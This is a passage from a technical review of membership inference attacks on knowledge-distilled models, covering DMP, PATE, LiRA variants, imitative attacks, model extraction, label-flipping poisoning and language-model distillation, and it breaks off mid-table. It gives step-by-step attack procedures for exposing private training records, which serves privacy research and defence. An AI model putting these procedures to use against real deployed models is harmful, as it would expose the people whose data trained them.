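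These results show that PATE is a poor choice for an owner with 25,000 pictures and a handful of teachers. They do not show how it performs with the many more teachers that a large dataset allows, where each vote matters less and the same noise does less damage. As with DP-SGD, the comparison also does not count the privacy proof as an advantage. The attack did no better than guessing against any of the PATE students in the comparison, including the one with an epsilon of 11,684.

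### The amount of reference data and the temperature

Using less reference data also improves privacy but lowers accuracy. On Purchase, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr varied the size of the reference set while keeping the teacher fixed. With more reference inputs, the student became more accurate and the attack on it more successful, as expected from a bound that adds a term for every input. Both increases levelled off as the student approached the teacher's test accuracy of 77%. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr suggest that beyond this point the teacher's errors act as noise in the student's training data, which limits what the student can learn about both the task and the members.

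They also reported that a higher temperature protects members. For AlexNet on CIFAR-100, raising it from 2 to 6 reduced attack accuracy from 57.4% to 52.5% and the student's accuracy from 37.3% to 32.8%. At a temperature of 8, attack accuracy fell to 51.7% and the student's accuracy to 12.3%. Because the student also lost accuracy, these figures do not isolate the effect of temperature. Jagielski and colleagues later found the opposite effect where accuracy stayed the same.

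### How much the attacks could detect

All these comparisons measure privacy by attack accuracy, an average that can hide the complete exposure of a few records. An attacker who was certain about one record in ten and guessed the rest would score close to the 55.3% measured on Purchase. The experiments cannot rule this out, because they include no true positive rates at low false positive rates and no results for individual records. Song and Mittal had criticised earlier defences for relying on such averages, and found that the risk varied widely between records in the same training set.

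The four attacks tested were also a narrow selection. The loss threshold reportedly did about as well as an attacker would by checking only whether each answer is correct, so it made little or no use of the model's confidence. The tests did not include the per-class thresholds that had exposed the weakness of adversarial regularisation, or LiRA, which Carlini and colleagues published only after DMP had appeared.

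A fair test also needs an attacker who knows the defence and adapts to it. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tried one such attack, which relied on both members and the selected reference inputs receiving low-entropy answers. The attacker called a record a member if it was close to some reference input, and did about as well as guessing. That attack fails whenever closeness to a reference input is unrelated to entropy, even if the student reveals a lot about individual members. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr left stronger adaptive attacks to future work, and Jagielski and colleagues later built one by running the whole distillation procedure on shadow models.

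## Can the teacher's training examples still be identified through the student?

Some of the teacher's training examples can still be identified through the student. Jagielski and colleagues adapted LiRA to distilled students and found that distillation made the teacher's members harder to identify on average, but a minority remained almost as easy to identify as if the owner had released the teacher itself.

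### The test

In Jagielski and colleagues' main experiments, only the teacher's data is private, and the attacker knows the reference data. The attacker queries the student and sees its outputs, but does not need its weights. They also tested sensitive reference data and students trained on the teacher's own dataset.

| Dataset | Teacher's records | Student's records | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
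| CIFAR-10 | 30,000 | 14,725 | ResNet-9, a small image network |
| Purchase | 20,000 | 20,000 | one hidden layer of 256 units |
| Texas | 20,000 | 20,000 | one hidden layer of 512 units |
| WikiText103 (text from Wikipedia) | 500,000 | the remainder | a four-layer language model |

The researchers removed 5,275 duplicate pictures from CIFAR-10 before splitting it. This favours the defence because it keeps near-copies of private pictures out of the reference data. The students were accurate enough to be useful, scoring about 88% on CIFAR-10, 74–75% on Purchase and 54–55% on Texas.

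Jagielski and colleagues trained each teacher on a random subset of the teacher data, so every record in that data was used to train some teachers and not others. They ran their attacks on more than 1,000 models, usually with 100 shadow models for calibration. For each record, they calculated how often the attacker correctly decided whether the teacher had trained on it. With this many models, the standard error of each record's rate is about 1.5 percentage points.

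### Distillation cannot add to the risk

The best possible attack on the teacher is at least as good as the best possible attack on the student, because anyone who holds the teacher can distil a student from it and attack that student. This is an instance of the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing data cannot add information about where the data came from.

The argument assumes that the reference data depends on the private data only through the teacher, if at all. This assumption fails if the owner deletes near-copies of private records from a known public collection, because a gap in the collection may reveal that a matching record was private. Jagielski and colleagues avoided the problem by removing duplicates before dividing the data.

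The inequality does not determine how much the risk falls. The teacher's answers on the reference data compress the information in the teacher, which could remove nearly all traces of a training record or hardly any.

### Two attacks on the student

Both attacks use LiRA's comparison between models trained with and without a record. They differ in which models supply the comparison.

In Transfer LiRA, the attacker trains shadow teachers, half of them with the record in question in their training data, and fits the IN and OUT distributions to the two groups' scores on that record. The attacker then queries the real student on the record and checks which distribution its score fits better. The shadow models are not distilled, so the attack works only to the extent that students respond to the record as their teachers do.

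In End-to-End LiRA, the attacker distils every shadow teacher into a shadow student on the same reference data the owner used. The IN distribution comes from students whose teachers trained on the record, and the OUT distribution from students whose teachers did not. The attacker can therefore compare the real student's score with scores from models of the same kind.

| What the attacker needs | Transfer LiRA | End-to-End LiRA |
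|---|---|---|
| Data from the same population as the teacher's | yes | yes |
| The records to test, before training the shadow models | yes | yes |
| The student's reference data | no | yes |
| Models to train for each comparison | one | two |

An example with invented numbers shows why the second attack is stronger. Suppose an unusual picture produces the following average probabilities for its correct class, with LiRA's log-odds scores in brackets:

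| | Teacher trained on the picture | Teacher did not |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow teachers | 0.95 (2.94) | 0.10 (−2.20) |
| Shadow students | 0.30 (−0.85) | 0.10 (−2.20) |

The real student gives the correct class a probability of 0.30. Assuming that all the scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, this result is about 38 times as likely under End-to-End LiRA if the teacher trained on the picture as if it did not. Transfer LiRA gives the opposite result, because the student's score of −0.85 is far closer to −2.20 than to 2.94. Distillation has removed most of the difference that the picture made to the teacher, but an attacker who knows what scores to expect from a student can still easily recognise what remains.

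The original DMP design keeps the reference data private, which would rule out End-to-End LiRA in the form described here, but Transfer LiRA would still be possible. DMP also recommends selecting reference inputs by entropy, which the main experiment did not do. Jagielski and colleagues tested that rule separately and still found leakage.

### What happened to individual records

Attacks on the student were less successful on average than attacks on the teacher, both in accuracy and in the true positive rate at a low false positive rate. However, the protection varied widely between records. On CIFAR-10, End-to-End LiRA's accuracy fell by less than 8 percentage points for 5% of the records, or about 1,500 pictures. For the same share of records on Purchase and Texas, about 1,000 each, it fell by less than 5 and 4 points respectively. An attacker who was right about one of these CIFAR-10 pictures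 80% of the time with access to the teacher would still be right more than 72% of the time with access only to the student.

The attacker's accuracy on a record can drop only slightly because it was already close to chance, even if the defence worked. If the attacker is right about a record 53% of the time on the teacher, distillation can remove at most three percentage points before the attacker is guessing. But the records with small drops varied widely in how exposed they had been in the teacher, so low starting accuracy does not explain all of the small drops.

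Jagielski and colleagues write that "a large fraction" of each dataset stayed nearly as exposed as before. Their figures are for one record in twenty, and imply that the other 95% gained at least 8, 5 or 4 points of protection, depending on the dataset. This is a good result for an owner who cares about the typical record, but not for one who has promised privacy to every patient, for whom a thousand exceptions are too many.

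Records that were more exposed in the teacher also tended to be more exposed in the student. Anything that makes the teacher leak less is therefore likely to help, and Jagielski and colleagues recommend combining distillation with methods such as differentially private training. But among records that were equally exposed in the teacher, some became much safer after distillation and others barely changed, so an owner who tests only the teacher cannot tell exactly which records the student will expose. To investigate how information about the teacher's training records reaches the student, Jagielski and colleagues built a further attack that uses only the teacher's answers about other inputs.

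### Why the original tests missed these records

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's attacker had more access in some respects, including to the student's weights and half of the members, but the attack was weak because of how it used this knowledge.

Their white-box attack trains a single function $h$ to turn the features $F$ of the student's response to a record into the probability that the record is a member. The training maximises

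$$G(h) = \frac{1}{|D^A|}\sum_{(x,y) \in D^A} \log h(F) + \frac{1}{|D'^A|}\sum_{(x,y) \in D'^A} \log\big(1 - h(F)\big),$$

where $D^A$ contains the members the attacker already knows and $D'^A$ contains known non-members. Both terms are averages, so $h$ learns whatever pattern separates most members from most non-members. Like a loss threshold, it makes no correction for how easy each record is.

In the example above, the student's loss on the unusual picture is 1.20, and its top answer may well be wrong. Most records with such a high loss are non-members, so a loss threshold would classify this one as a non-member, and a function trained on averages probably would too. A probability of 0.30 is evidence of membership because it is high for this particular picture, and the attacker can only learn that from other students.

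Jagielski and colleagues also ran a simple threshold attack, similar to the one in the DMP experiments, on their own students. End-to-End LiRA did significantly better on the same students, so the difference comes from the choice of attack. The low attack accuracies reported for DMP were therefore correct for the attacks used, but they greatly understated the risk to the most exposed records.

### How realistic the attack is

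End-to-End LiRA requires an attacker who already has the full record, a supply of similar data and the student's reference data. Jagielski and colleagues acknowledge that such an attacker is well informed, but they chose these assumptions to measure the worst case, since earlier work had tested distillation only against weaker attacks. An outsider without the reference data, or with only part of the record, would do worse.

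The computation required depends on the model. The code that Jagielski and colleagues adapted for CIFAR-10 trains a network in under 15 seconds, and at that speed an attacker could train 100 shadow teachers and 100 shadow students in less than an hour. For a larger CIFAR-10 network, Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Imitative Membership Inference Attack* that ordinary LiRA with 256 shadow models took about six days on a modern graphics processor. Distilling each shadow model would take additional time.

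Work on ordinary models gives further reason for caution about what an attacker could achieve in practice. Jebreel and Sánchez ran LiRA on CIFAR-10 twelve times, changing only the random seed, and compared which records each run flagged as vulnerable at a very strict target false positive rate of 0.001%. For any two runs, about half of the records flagged by either were flagged by both. Only 367 of the 4,833 records flagged at least once were flagged in all twelve runs. Ranking the records by how strongly LiRA separated members from non-members was more reliable, with an average correlation of 0.83 between runs.

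The per-record figures for distillation still hold despite these results, because they come from more than 1,000 models, which averages out most of the randomness in training. The results matter for an attacker who has only one student to examine. Even if the attack is right about a record 80% of the time, it may be wrong about that record on this student, and the attacker has no way to check.

Ordinary precautions against overfitting weakened LiRA on Purchase as well as on CIFAR-10. On Purchase, the share of members that Jebreel and Sánchez could identify at a false positive rate of 0.1% fell from 4.5% to 0.8%. If the link between exposure in the teacher and exposure in the student holds, a teacher trained with these precautions should produce a safer student. Jebreel and Sánchez did not test distillation, so the size of that benefit is unknown.

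### Cheaper attacks

*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) calls LiRA too resource-intensive for most realistic scenarios because it needs 32 to 256 shadow models. Several newer attacks need fewer, including RMIA, which uses one to four but requires more queries. *Toward Efficient Inference Attacks* (2025) reduces the resources needed by having shadow models share components.

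The imitative attack of Du and colleagues goes further by using the target model to build the comparison. Ordinary shadow models vary a great deal because they have no connection to the target, which is why LiRA needs so many of them. Du and colleagues instead train ten pairs of models to imitate the target. In the version where the attacker knows the record in advance, each pair comes about as follows:

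1. The attacker queries the target on other data and trains a copy to match its outputs, with extra weight on the correct class and the most likely wrong class. This copy stands in for a model that never trained on the record.
2. The attacker continues training the copy on data that includes the record and its true label. The result stands in for a model that did train on it.

The attacker then compares the target's score $s$ on the record with the average scores of the two groups:

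$$\Lambda = (s - \bar{s}_{\text{out}})^2 - (s - \bar{s}_{\text{in}})^2$$

A larger value means that the target behaves more like the models trained on the record. On ordinary models, the imitative attack identified more members than LiRA at a false positive rate of 0.1%, with about a twentieth of the computing time:

| Dataset | LiRA: members found | LiRA: hours | Imitative attack: members found | Imitative attack: hours |
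|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.6% | 142 | 3.6% | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 18.0% | 288 | 19.8% | 14.1 |
| Purchase | 11.3% | 2.9 | 16.6% | 0.14 |
| Texas | 24.2% | 3.4 | 24.9% | 0.16 |

Du and colleagues tested the attack against DP-SGD but not against distilled students, and it would probably need changes to work well on them. Step 2 trains a copy directly on the record, whereas the record affects a student only through its teacher. In the earlier example, a copy trained on the unusual picture might score about 2.94, as the shadow teachers did. With the student's score of −0.85, $\Lambda$ would be about −12.5, which suggests a non-member. Transfer LiRA fails on the picture for the same reason. An attacker could correct this by training teachers on the record and distilling them, but the attack would then save less computation.

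Attacks that infer membership from the model's weights face a more basic obstacle. *ImpMIA* (2025) does not require knowledge of how the target was trained, but it looks for the records on which the target itself was trained. A distilled student is trained on the reference inputs, so the attack would look for those rather than the teacher's training examples.

Some recent attacks involve distillation in other settings. *Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation* (Shi, Ouyang and Wang, 2025) adapts LiRA to a system in which several participants train together by sharing their models' answers on public data. The attacker runs the central server and can obtain the private models' answers on the target record itself, which DMP is meant to prevent by keeping the teacher secret. *Leaky Students* (Lu, Patterson and colleagues, 2026) and *On Membership Inference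 Attacks in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describe direct attacks on students, but those students are language models. End-to-End LiRA remains the most informative of these attacks for testing distilled classifiers. Attacks on ordinary models now need less computation than they used to, which suggests that End-to-End LiRA could also come to need less.

### Copied models

The same results apply when someone distils a model without its owner's permission. In model extraction, an attacker sends many inputs to a model that is available online (the teacher) and trains a local copy (the student) on its answers. Jagielski and colleagues point out that the attacker can run membership inference on the copy to learn about the original's training data, without querying the original on the records being tested.

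An attacker who can query the original freely gains no information from a copy, because by the data processing inequality the copy cannot reveal more than the original. A copy does make the attack more secret and convenient. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that an attacker can study a copy offline, beyond the original's access controls and usage limits. An owner who watches for suspicious queries about particular patients would see only queries about other data.

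Copying also removes a protection that DMP relies on. A DMP owner can choose reference inputs with confident answers, but in extraction the attacker chooses the inputs. *Marich* (Karmakar and Basu, 2023) starts from the inputs about which the current copy is most uncertain, because their answers are the most informative. It aims to make an accurate copy from few queries, but its rule for choosing inputs is close to the opposite of DMP's.

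Karmakar and Basu also ran membership inference on their copies. They copied a CIFAR-10 classifier with 8,429 queries, using pictures from a different public collection and receiving only hard labels. The copy classified only 56% of test pictures correctly, but membership inference on it was 90.4% accurate, compared with 93.6% on the original. These results are little evidence that individual records can be identified, because the members were CIFAR-10 photographs and the non-members were images of handwritten letters. An attacker could score well by telling photographs from handwriting.

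The per-record results of Jagielski and colleagues are better evidence because their members and non-members came from the same population. But their student models learned from soft labels on thousands of inputs similar to the private data. A copier who receives only hard labels or has only unrelated inputs to send may recover less.

Their findings also complicate the imitative attack, which treats a copy made without the record as equivalent to a model that never encountered it. If the original trained on the record, the copy may have learned something about it from the original's answers. The copy's score would then be closer to the original's, which would shrink the difference the attacker is looking for.

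## How does membership information pass through answers about other data?

A neural network uses the same weights for every input. When training on a private record changes the teacher's weights, its answers about other inputs shift too, usually by very little. The student trains on thousands of these answers and can learn the shifts without processing the record.

Jagielski and colleagues illustrate this with a CIFAR-10 picture of a red parrot, labelled "bird". They could tell with 73% accuracy whether a teacher had trained on the parrot from the teacher's answers on just ten of the student's pictures. Only two of the ten showed birds, and the rest showed other things in similar shades of red. A teacher that had trained on the parrot scored these other pictures as slightly more bird-like. For some other private pictures, most of the informative inputs came from the same class as the private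 picture.

### An attack that uses only the teacher's answers

The parrot result comes from an attack that never queries the target model on the private record. The attacker has only the reference inputs and the teacher's answers to them.

1. Train shadow teachers, some with the private record and some without it, and query them all on the reference inputs.
2. For each reference input, note the raw score that each shadow teacher gives to the private record's own label. For the parrot, this is the score for "bird", even if the input shows a truck.
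3. Fit one normal distribution to the scores from teachers trained on the record and another to the scores from the other teachers. Keep only the inputs for which the two means are furthest apart.
4. Take the real teacher's score $s_i$ on each remaining input and multiply the likelihood ratios:

$$\Lambda = \prod_{i} \frac{\mathcal{N}(s_i;\ \mu_{\text{in},i},\ \sigma_{\text{in},i}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(s_i;\ \mu_{\text{out},i},\ \sigma_{\text{out},i}^2)}$$

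Jagielski and colleagues tried a more direct adaptation of LiRA on CIFAR-10, using the score for each reference input's own class and multiplying the ratios for all the inputs. It did no better than chance. When they instead used the score for the private record's label and kept only ten inputs per record, the attack found only 0.1% of members at a false positive rate of 0.01%, which is ten times as many as guessing would find.

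The private record's label matters because training on the parrot teaches the model to answer "bird" for similar inputs. As a result, on a picture of a red truck, the score for "bird" changes more than the score for "truck".

The attacker also has to discard most inputs, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the ten pictures in the parrot example were independent and equally informative. They would give 73% accuracy together if each shifted the score by only 0.39 standard deviations, which would give 58% accuracy alone. The attacker has to estimate these small shifts from shadow models. With 4,000 shadow models, multiplying the ratios for all 14,725 reference pictures would include so many chance shifts that accuracy would fall to about 57%.

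The same calculation explains why the attack needs so many shadow models. With 100, the largest accidental shift among the 14,725 pictures would be about 0.8 standard deviations, twice the size of the real shifts, so the attacker would keep the wrong pictures. Jagielski and colleagues used 4,000, which would reduce the largest accidental shift to about 0.13. They describe the attack as generally impractical and intended it as a way to explain the leak.

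They also ran the attack on Purchase and Texas. On all three datasets it was less accurate on average than attacking the teacher directly, but for some records it was nearly as accurate. The most exposed records in Texas, the hospital dataset, kept the largest share of their exposure.

### Why the student is easier to attack than the answers

Attacks on the student worked better than this attack on the answers, even though those answers were the student's only source of information about the private records. By the data processing inequality, the best possible attack on the answers must be at least as good as the best attack on the student.

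But the attack described above is far from the best possible, because it uses one score from each of a few answers and treats those scores as independent. The student is trained on every probability in every answer. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that the student interpolates between the reference inputs, which makes the information easier to extract. If many red pictures have slightly raised scores for "bird", the student learns to give red things a higher score for "bird", and its response to the parrot combines all those small shifts. End-to-End LiRA then compares only one score per student, so it needs far fewer shadow models.

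### Memorised facts in soft labels

Soft labels can convey much more than membership. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) tested whether a student could learn facts that its teacher had memorised but that were missing from the student's training data. They gave random inputs random labels, so the teacher had no pattern to learn and could only memorise. They then trained the student on the teacher's soft labels for some of these records and tested it on the rest.

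| What the teacher memorised | Share of records given to the student | Student's accuracy on the other records | Accuracy of guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a plane, 3 classes | 60% | about 50% | 33% |
| Points in a plane, 20 classes | 60% | about 66% | 5% |
| Sequences of three numbers, 1,000 classes | 20% | 21.3% | 0.1% |
| Sequences of three numbers, 1,000 classes | 50% | 52.4% | 0.1% |
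| Sequences of three numbers, 1,000 classes | 80% | 65.2% | 0.1% |

The experiments with points used small networks, while those with number sequences used the language model GPT-2 as both teacher and student. In the experiments with points, students that received only hard labels did about as well as guessing, at around 30% and 6%.

This kind of leak also reveals membership. An attacker who knows a record's label could call the record a member whenever the student gives that label. For the last row of the table, this attack would identify 65% of the members that the student was not trained on, while wrongly labelling about 0.1% of non-members as members.

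In some settings the student recovered every missing label. This can happen in logistic regression with two classes, where the model has one weight for each number in the input and its raw score is a weighted sum of those numbers. Each exact score the student receives gives it a linear equation in the teacher's unknown weights. If there are 1,600 weights, 1,600 independent equations determine them all, and the student can then reproduce all the teacher's answers. Behrens and Zdeborová found that a teacher of this size could memorise random labels for about 3,100 records. If it had memorised 2,500 and the student received its scores for 2,000, the student could work out the labels of the other 500.

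Larger models can also leak in this way. Behrens and Zdeborová trained small transformers (the type of network behind language models) to add two numbers modulo 113, and stopped training each teacher once it had memorised its examples but before it learned the general rule. Students given enough soft labels at a temperature of 10 answered all the teacher's other training examples correctly. On sums the teacher had never seen, they did no better than the teacher. In networks with one hidden layer trained on random data, the student's accuracy could jump to 100% during training, as it switched from memorising individual soft labels to matching the teacher on all inputs. The GPT-2 students never reached this point.

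With 100 classes, a student that would otherwise have matched the teacher became less accurate on the missing records when even the smallest probability in each soft label was set to zero. In another test, Behrens and Zdeborová removed all records of one class from the student's training data, and the student still did well on that class. It did badly on the class when they kept those records but deleted the class's probability from the soft labels of all other records. Much of the information about the class was in the soft labels of records from other classes.

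Two features of these experiments make leakage more likely. The data was artificial and, in most experiments, had no general pattern. The student also trained on some of the teacher's training records, which DMP's separate reference data is meant to prevent.

Evidence from real benchmarks is more reassuring. *Data Laundering* (2024) trained a teacher on a benchmark's test questions and distilled a student on other data, and the student scored better than chance on the test. But when Luo, Vázquez and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect on eight classification benchmarks in *Knowledge Distillation as Decontamination?*, the gain in the student's test score was statistically insignificant on all but two, and always smaller than the gain from training on the test questions directly. A test score is an average, though, so it could stay almost the same even if the student had learned a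 few records very well.

### Near-duplicates and poisoned data

Information about a private record leaks most directly through a reference input that is almost identical to it. To measure this, Jagielski and colleagues put back the near-duplicate pictures they had removed from CIFAR-10. For private pictures with a near-duplicate in the reference data, the attack through the teacher's answers became significantly more accurate, as did attacks on the student. Removing near-duplicates therefore protects these records, but it does not protect the parrot picture, whose most informative inputs shared little with it except colour.

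An attacker may also be able to poison the teacher's training data by adding records to it. Jagielski and colleagues used a known method called label flipping, in which the attacker inserts copies of the target record with a wrong label. If the real record is also in the data, it counteracts these copies, so its presence changes the teacher more than it otherwise would.

Poisoning made records easier to identify from the teacher, and the teacher's answers on reference inputs revealed correspondingly more about them. A poisoned record leaked about as much through those answers as an unpoisoned record that was equally exposed in the teacher, so poisoning made distillation neither more nor less effective as a defence.

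The attack did not specifically target the reference data. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that an attacker who could add to that data might insert duplicates of the target record, because the teacher's answers to them would be especially revealing. This is a particular risk for an owner who takes reference data from a source that anyone can add to.

### Reference data from a different population

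Near-duplicates increase the leak, but so can reference data that is very different from the private data. Jagielski and colleagues trained teachers on CIFAR-10 and used pictures from CIFAR-100, which has no classes in common with it, as the reference data. Attacks on the resulting students were more successful than attacks on students trained with CIFAR-10 reference pictures.

They attribute this to the entropy of the teacher's answers. A CIFAR-10 teacher has no correct class for a CIFAR-100 picture, so it often spreads its probabilities over several classes, and these less certain answers can carry more information about the private data. To test this, they trained students on equal-sized sets of CIFAR-100 pictures chosen for low-entropy answers, for high-entropy answers, or at random. The leak grew with entropy. Even the low-entropy set, with a mean entropy of 0.39, leaked more than the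 CIFAR-10 pictures, which had a mean of 0.24.

The result supports DMP's rule of choosing inputs with confident answers, but the low-entropy students still leaked, even though Jagielski and colleagues had also removed near-duplicates. An owner who has to use reference data from a different population may also find few inputs that the teacher answers confidently.

Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern on two benchmarks where the student had initially gained almost nothing from the teacher's knowledge of the test questions. When they made the student's training data less similar to those questions, the gain became more significant. They measured test scores rather than membership, so the cause may be different.

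Research on "subliminal learning" uses reference data unrelated to the task. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes a set-up in which a teacher learns to read handwritten digits, and a student trains on random noise to match extra outputs of the teacher that do not stand for any digit. The student can still acquire some of the teacher's behaviour. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, found that training steps that brought the student's extra outputs closer to the teacher's also tended, weakly but consistently, to move the student towards that behaviour. These experiments show that meaningless inputs are not automatically safe, but they do not test membership inference, and the teacher and student start from the same weights.

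### The student's accuracy

A less accurate student is not necessarily more private. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Jagielski and colleagues, three changes that made attacks more successful either lowered the student's accuracy or barely affected it:

| Change | Success of attacks | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Using CIFAR-100 reference pictures instead of CIFAR-10 | higher | fell from 88% to about 85% |
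| Putting near-duplicates back into the reference data | higher | fell from 88% to about 87.5% |
| Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 4 | higher | stayed at about 88% |

An owner can avoid all three of these changes without losing accuracy. Other choices trade privacy against accuracy. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's student models became more accurate but easier to attack when they trained on higher-entropy answers. *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that smaller student language models often leaked less than larger ones but performed worse.

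### Does a higher temperature help or hurt?

Studies disagree about temperature. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr recommend raising it, because flatter probabilities should contain less information about members. Their results for AlexNet on CIFAR-100 were as follows:

| Temperature | Student's accuracy on the teacher's private pictures | Student's accuracy on fresh pictures | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
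| 2 | 46.6% | 37.3% | 57.4% |
| 4 | 42.2% | 35.7% | 55.6% |
| 6 | 36.4% | 32.8% | 52.5% |
| 8 | 12.1% | 12.3% | 51.7% |

At a temperature of 8, the student no longer did better on the private pictures than on fresh ones, but it had also learned too little about either to be of much use.

Jagielski and colleagues tested temperatures from 0.1 to 4 on CIFAR-10 with End-to-End LiRA. Lowering the temperature from 4 to 0.1 reduced the share of members identified at a 0.1% false positive rate by a factor of about four, with little change in the student's accuracy. At 0.1, soft labels are close to hard labels, so they lose most of the information in the small probabilities. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that Shejwalkar and Houmansadr saw the opposite effect because their students became less accurate.

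That probably explains the results at a temperature of 8, but is less convincing between 2 and 4, where accuracy on fresh pictures fell by only 1.6 points and attack accuracy still fell by 1.8. The choice of attack may explain some of the remaining difference. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's attack can succeed largely because the student classifies more private pictures correctly than fresh ones, and that gap narrowed from 9.3 to 6.5 points. LiRA can also detect a small change in an individual record's score, even if the student gets the record wrong whether or not it was in the teacher's data. A higher temperature could therefore reduce the average gap while making some records easier to identify. This is a conjecture, because neither study tested both attacks across the same temperatures.

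Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, found that a higher temperature reduced memorisation, and they note the contrast with Jagielski and colleagues. But they used a different measure, counting a training text as memorised only if the student, given its first 50 tokens (words or parts of words), produced exactly the next 50. A model's outputs can reveal that a text was in the training data even if the model can't reproduce it word for word.

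Their student also trained on the same texts as the teacher, whereas a DMP student never sees the private records. A higher temperature lowers the probability the teacher gives to the exact next word, which plausibly makes it harder for a student trained on a private text to recite it. A student trained only on other data can learn about a private record only through patterns in the teacher's answers, and a higher temperature makes the small probabilities in those patterns more prominent.

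Behrens and Zdeborová's experiments agree with those of Jagielski and colleagues. Students trained at a temperature of 10 recovered many of the teacher's memorised examples, while at 0.1 their performance did not depend on which teacher had supplied the labels. The leak cannot keep growing as the temperature rises, because at an extremely high temperature all the probabilities become equal and contain no information about the members or the task.

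For a student trained on separate reference data, the test by Jagielski and colleagues is the most relevant, because it used the strongest attack and kept accuracy nearly constant. The test favours a low temperature, but the effect was modest and was measured on only one dataset. The result also applies only if the teacher's answers stay secret, because an attacker who obtains the temperature-scaled scores can multiply them by the temperature to recover the originals.

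## Does the protection hold for language models and graph models?

Distillation often reduces what language models and graph models reveal about private data, but it does not reliably hide which records were used. Published results can seem to contradict each other because researchers use the word "distillation" for three different arrangements of the private data:

| Who learns from the private data | What the student trains on | What the experiment tests |
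|---|---|---|
| The teacher only | Separate public text, with the teacher's probabilities | Whether the student hides the teacher's members |
| The teacher and the student | The same private text, with the teacher's probabilities | Whether distillation is safer than training a small model directly |
| The student, from a teacher that can see private answers | The student's own answers, with the teacher's probabilities | Whether the private answers leave a trace in the student |

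Only the arrangement with separate public text matches DMP.

A language model predicts text one token at a time, so it resembles a classifier whose classes are the tens of thousands of possible next tokens. Because the teacher produces a soft label at every position, one document can give the student hundreds of them. Jagielski and colleagues included a small language model, trained on Wikipedia text, in their tests of distilled students. Later studies use larger models and more varied distillation methods.

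### Private text for the teacher, public text for the student

*Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation* took both kinds of text from a collection of instructions and answers written by employees of the software company Databricks. The teacher trained on 5,500 records and the student on another 5,500, and the researchers checked that the two sets had no duplicates. They then tested whether the attacks could distinguish 1,000 of the teacher's records from 1,000 that neither model had trained on. The teachers came from the model families GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights), OPT (2.7 billion) and LLaMA-2 (7 billion). The students had between 0.1 billion and 3 billion weights.

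The study compared six distillation methods, which differ in the text they use and in the loss:

| Method | Text the student trains on | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| KD | Public text | Forward KL |
| SeqKD | The teacher's answers to public prompts | Forward KL |
| ImitKD | The student's own answers to public prompts | Forward KL |
| GKD | Public text | A mixture of forward and reverse KL |
| MiniLLM | Public text and the student's own answers | Reverse KL |
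| DistiLLM | The same, in proportions that change during training | A modified reverse KL |

Forward KL is the loss that DMP uses. Reverse KL swaps the roles of the teacher's probabilities $p$ and the student's probabilities $p_S$:

$$\text{reverse} = \sum_i p_{S,i} \log\frac{p_{S,i}}{p_i}.$$

Forward KL penalises the student for missing any token to which the teacher gives nonzero probability. Reverse KL weights each token by the student's own probability, so the penalty is small if the student leaves out tokens to which the teacher gives low probability.

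The researchers ran seven attacks. Four used only the target model's probabilities for a text. Another two also compared its loss with another language model's, to correct for texts that are easy to predict, and one used the target model's weights. None of them trained distilled shadow models, as End-to-End LiRA does, so a stronger attack might find more leakage.

The best attack on the teachers had an area under the curve of 0.98 for GPT-2 and OPT and 0.93 for LLaMA-2, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The students leaked less, but how much less depended on the distillation method. On the largest OPT student, the best attack scored from 0.64 with GKD to 0.83 with ImitKD.

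The improvement was much larger at a low false positive rate, which an attacker needs to make a confident accusation. At a rate of 1%, where random guessing finds 1% of members, the seven attacks found an average of 18% of the GPT-2 teacher's members and 37% of the OPT teacher's. Against the students, the averages fell to about 1.6% and 1.8%. The student averages include some weak attacks, but even the best attack found only about 60% more members than the others.

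Several choices by the owner affected the leak:

- **Student size.** Going from the largest OPT student to the smallest reduced the area under the curve by 11%. It also reduced the student's performance from 98% of the teacher's to 83%.
- **Loss.** Forward KL leaked the most and reverse KL the least. A plausible reason is that reverse KL gives the student less incentive to copy the teacher's small probabilities, which carried much of the leaked information in classifiers.
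- **The student's own answers.** Replacing all of the public text with text that the student had generated raised the area under the curve from 0.69 to 0.76 for a GPT-2 student and from 0.76 to 0.83 for an OPT student. The researchers suggest that the generated text may contain some of the private data.
- **The teacher's answers.** At a false positive rate of 1%, attacks on OPT students found two-thirds more members with SeqKD than with the other methods. The teacher can repeat sentences from its private data when it answers a public prompt, and the student then trains on those sentences directly.

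This last route does not exist for classifiers, which output only lists of probabilities. If an owner distils a language model on text the teacher generated, the student may train on private records even if every prompt is public.

*On Membership Inference Attacks in Knowledge Distillation* concludes that teachers protect their members better than students do. It compared 12 pairs of published teachers and students under three attacks. The attacks' overall accuracy was similar for both, but they recognised more of the members when run on the students.

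That conclusion does not follow from those results alone. If an attack is equally accurate overall but identifies more members, it must also mislabel more non-members as members. This would happen if the attack labelled more texts as members for students, which a different threshold could correct. The study also treats the teacher's training data as the student's. Its non-members are texts that appeared after both models, so an attack could succeed partly by recognising newer topics or language.

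The same study proposes five defences. Three simplify the student's architecture, and two make the trained student less likely to produce tokens from texts that an attack had identified as part of the teacher's training data. The study reports that all five made students harder to attack, but none comes with a proof.

### The same text for teacher and student

Borkar and colleagues compared two ways an owner could train a small model on a particular body of text, either directly or by distilling it from a larger model. They trained a 12-billion-parameter teacher from the Pythia family on one million passages of web text. They then trained two copies of a 1.4-billion-parameter model on the same passages, one in the ordinary way and one on the teacher's soft labels. They counted a passage as memorised only if the model could complete it word for word.

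| Share of passages memorised by | Pythia | OLMo-2 | Qwen-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.33% | 8.90% | 3.45% |
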